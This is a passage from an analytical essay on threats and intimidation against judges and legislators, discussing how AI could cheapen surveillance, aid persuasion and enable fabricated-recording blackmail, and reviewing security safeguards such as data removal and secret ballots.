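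Some intimidation takes little effort. Bloomberg Government's *US Marshals Deployments Strain Court Resources as Threats Rise* reported that dozens of judges have received pizzas they did not order, which show that the sender knows where they live. After Judge John Coughenour ruled on birthright citizenship in 2025, armed deputies came to his door because of a false report that he had killed his wife, CBS News reported. A bomb threat followed the next day.

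These threats come mostly from private individuals, and a president can benefit from them without ordering them. PBS's *Federal judges describe violent threats amid dehumanizing attacks from political leaders* reports the recent rise alongside attacks by Trump and his administration on judges who ruled against them. But the total number of threats was higher in 2023, before he returned to office, and in 2022 police arrested an armed man who had gone to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's home to kill him.

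Interviews cannot show how many rulings have changed because of threats, and judges who gave in have good reason to keep quiet. V-Dem's score for judicial constraints fell only slightly in 2025, which suggests that most judges have not given in.

### What AI might add

The most predictable change is cheaper monitoring. Sania and colleagues cite research showing that AI sharply cuts the labour surveillance requires. Montesinos had staff transcribing news broadcasts around the clock and 25 screens showing hidden-camera footage. But as with selective enforcement, AI adds little when there are only a few known targets.

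AI would help a government more in finding who in a large group is most likely to give in. Suppose a government needs to win over five of 45 opposing legislators, and AI gives it better information about their debts, ambitions and secrets. If that raises the chance that each gives in from 5% to 10%, the government's chance of getting at least five rises from 7% to 47%. This is conjecture, because there is no documented case of a government using AI to choose which legislators to press.

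The use of AI for mass harassment is also partly conjecture. The 700 calls to one judge show that crowds can already harass officials by phone. AI could let a few people produce as many messages, each written for its target, which would make it harder for an official to tell a small campaign from real public anger.

### Persuasion under scrutiny

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), an expanded and retitled version of the June 2026 persuasion study, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had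 opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

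These effects should be weaker on a judge. She hears the other side, which can answer a flood of claims. She discusses the case with colleagues, often has to publish her reasons, and may lose her reputation if she is wrong. The participants heard one side from a stranger, did not know whether it was an AI, and risked at most a pound. AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

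AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The fading matters less if a legislator votes the next day. It would also matter less if officials consulted the same AI assistant every week and someone else controlled its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work.

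### Fabricated evidence and the value of doubt

A ruler could use fabricated recordings to blackmail people who have done nothing wrong, without having to find a real secret or stage a compromising situation. In Maryland in 2024, a school employee used AI to make a recording in which his principal seemed to make racist remarks. The principal received threats and temporarily had to leave his post before police identified the recording as fake.

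A Turkish case is less clear. Muharrem İnce withdrew from the presidential race three days before the May 2023 election, after sexual images that supposedly showed him spread online. He had little support in the polls, so his withdrawal probably did not change the result, but it shows that a candidate may withdraw even over images he says are fake.

As fakes become common, people may stop believing recordings, which would make blackmail less effective. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested what happens when politicians dismiss a true scandal as misinformation. Politicians who did this won back support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. As fakes improve, the tactic may start to work against video too.

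The same doubt would protect corrupt officials. Kouri went on television to claim that the $15,000 was a personal loan, and hardly anyone believed him. Today he could call the tape a fake. Such doubt would have weakened both Montesinos's hold over the people he filmed and the evidence that brought him down. Exposing corruption would then depend more on evidence that is hard to forge all at once, such as receipts, bank records and witness testimony. AI can help journalists and prosecutors compare such records, and technical experts can find traces of spying that its victims never noticed, as Citizen Lab has done.

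### Safeguards that governments have tried

In 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas came to her home and killed her son. Congress responded in 2022 with a law to keep judges' personal details off the internet, and the U.S. Marshals Service runs a programme to remove those details. Its *First Interim Response Letter USMS Feb. 2026* (2026) answers part of a records request that asked how many judges had enrolled and how much data had been removed. Those figures would show the programme's reach, but not whether it prevents attacks.

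Some judges have panic buttons or private security, according to ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026). The Supreme Court has asked for $14.6 million to expand protection for its justices, and 45 state attorneys general support the request, WFAE's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson leads bipartisan group asking for more security* (2026) reported. More money would not change the fact that judges depend for protection on the executive they may rule against, because the Marshals Service belongs to the Justice Department. The government ethics group CREW's letter *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions* urges Congress and the judiciary to consider structural reforms to the service.

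In the 1990s, Peru had anonymous, hooded judges try terrorism suspects in secret. This protected the judges from reprisals but also from public scrutiny, and defendants could not know whether a judge had a reason to be biased.

Secret ballots protect legislators in a similar way, since neither a party leader nor a briber can check how anyone voted. South Korea's National Assembly votes on impeachment in secret. President Yoon's party weakened that protection in the first vote by walking out, because anyone who stayed behind was visible. When the party took part in the second vote, at least twelve of its members voted to impeach him.
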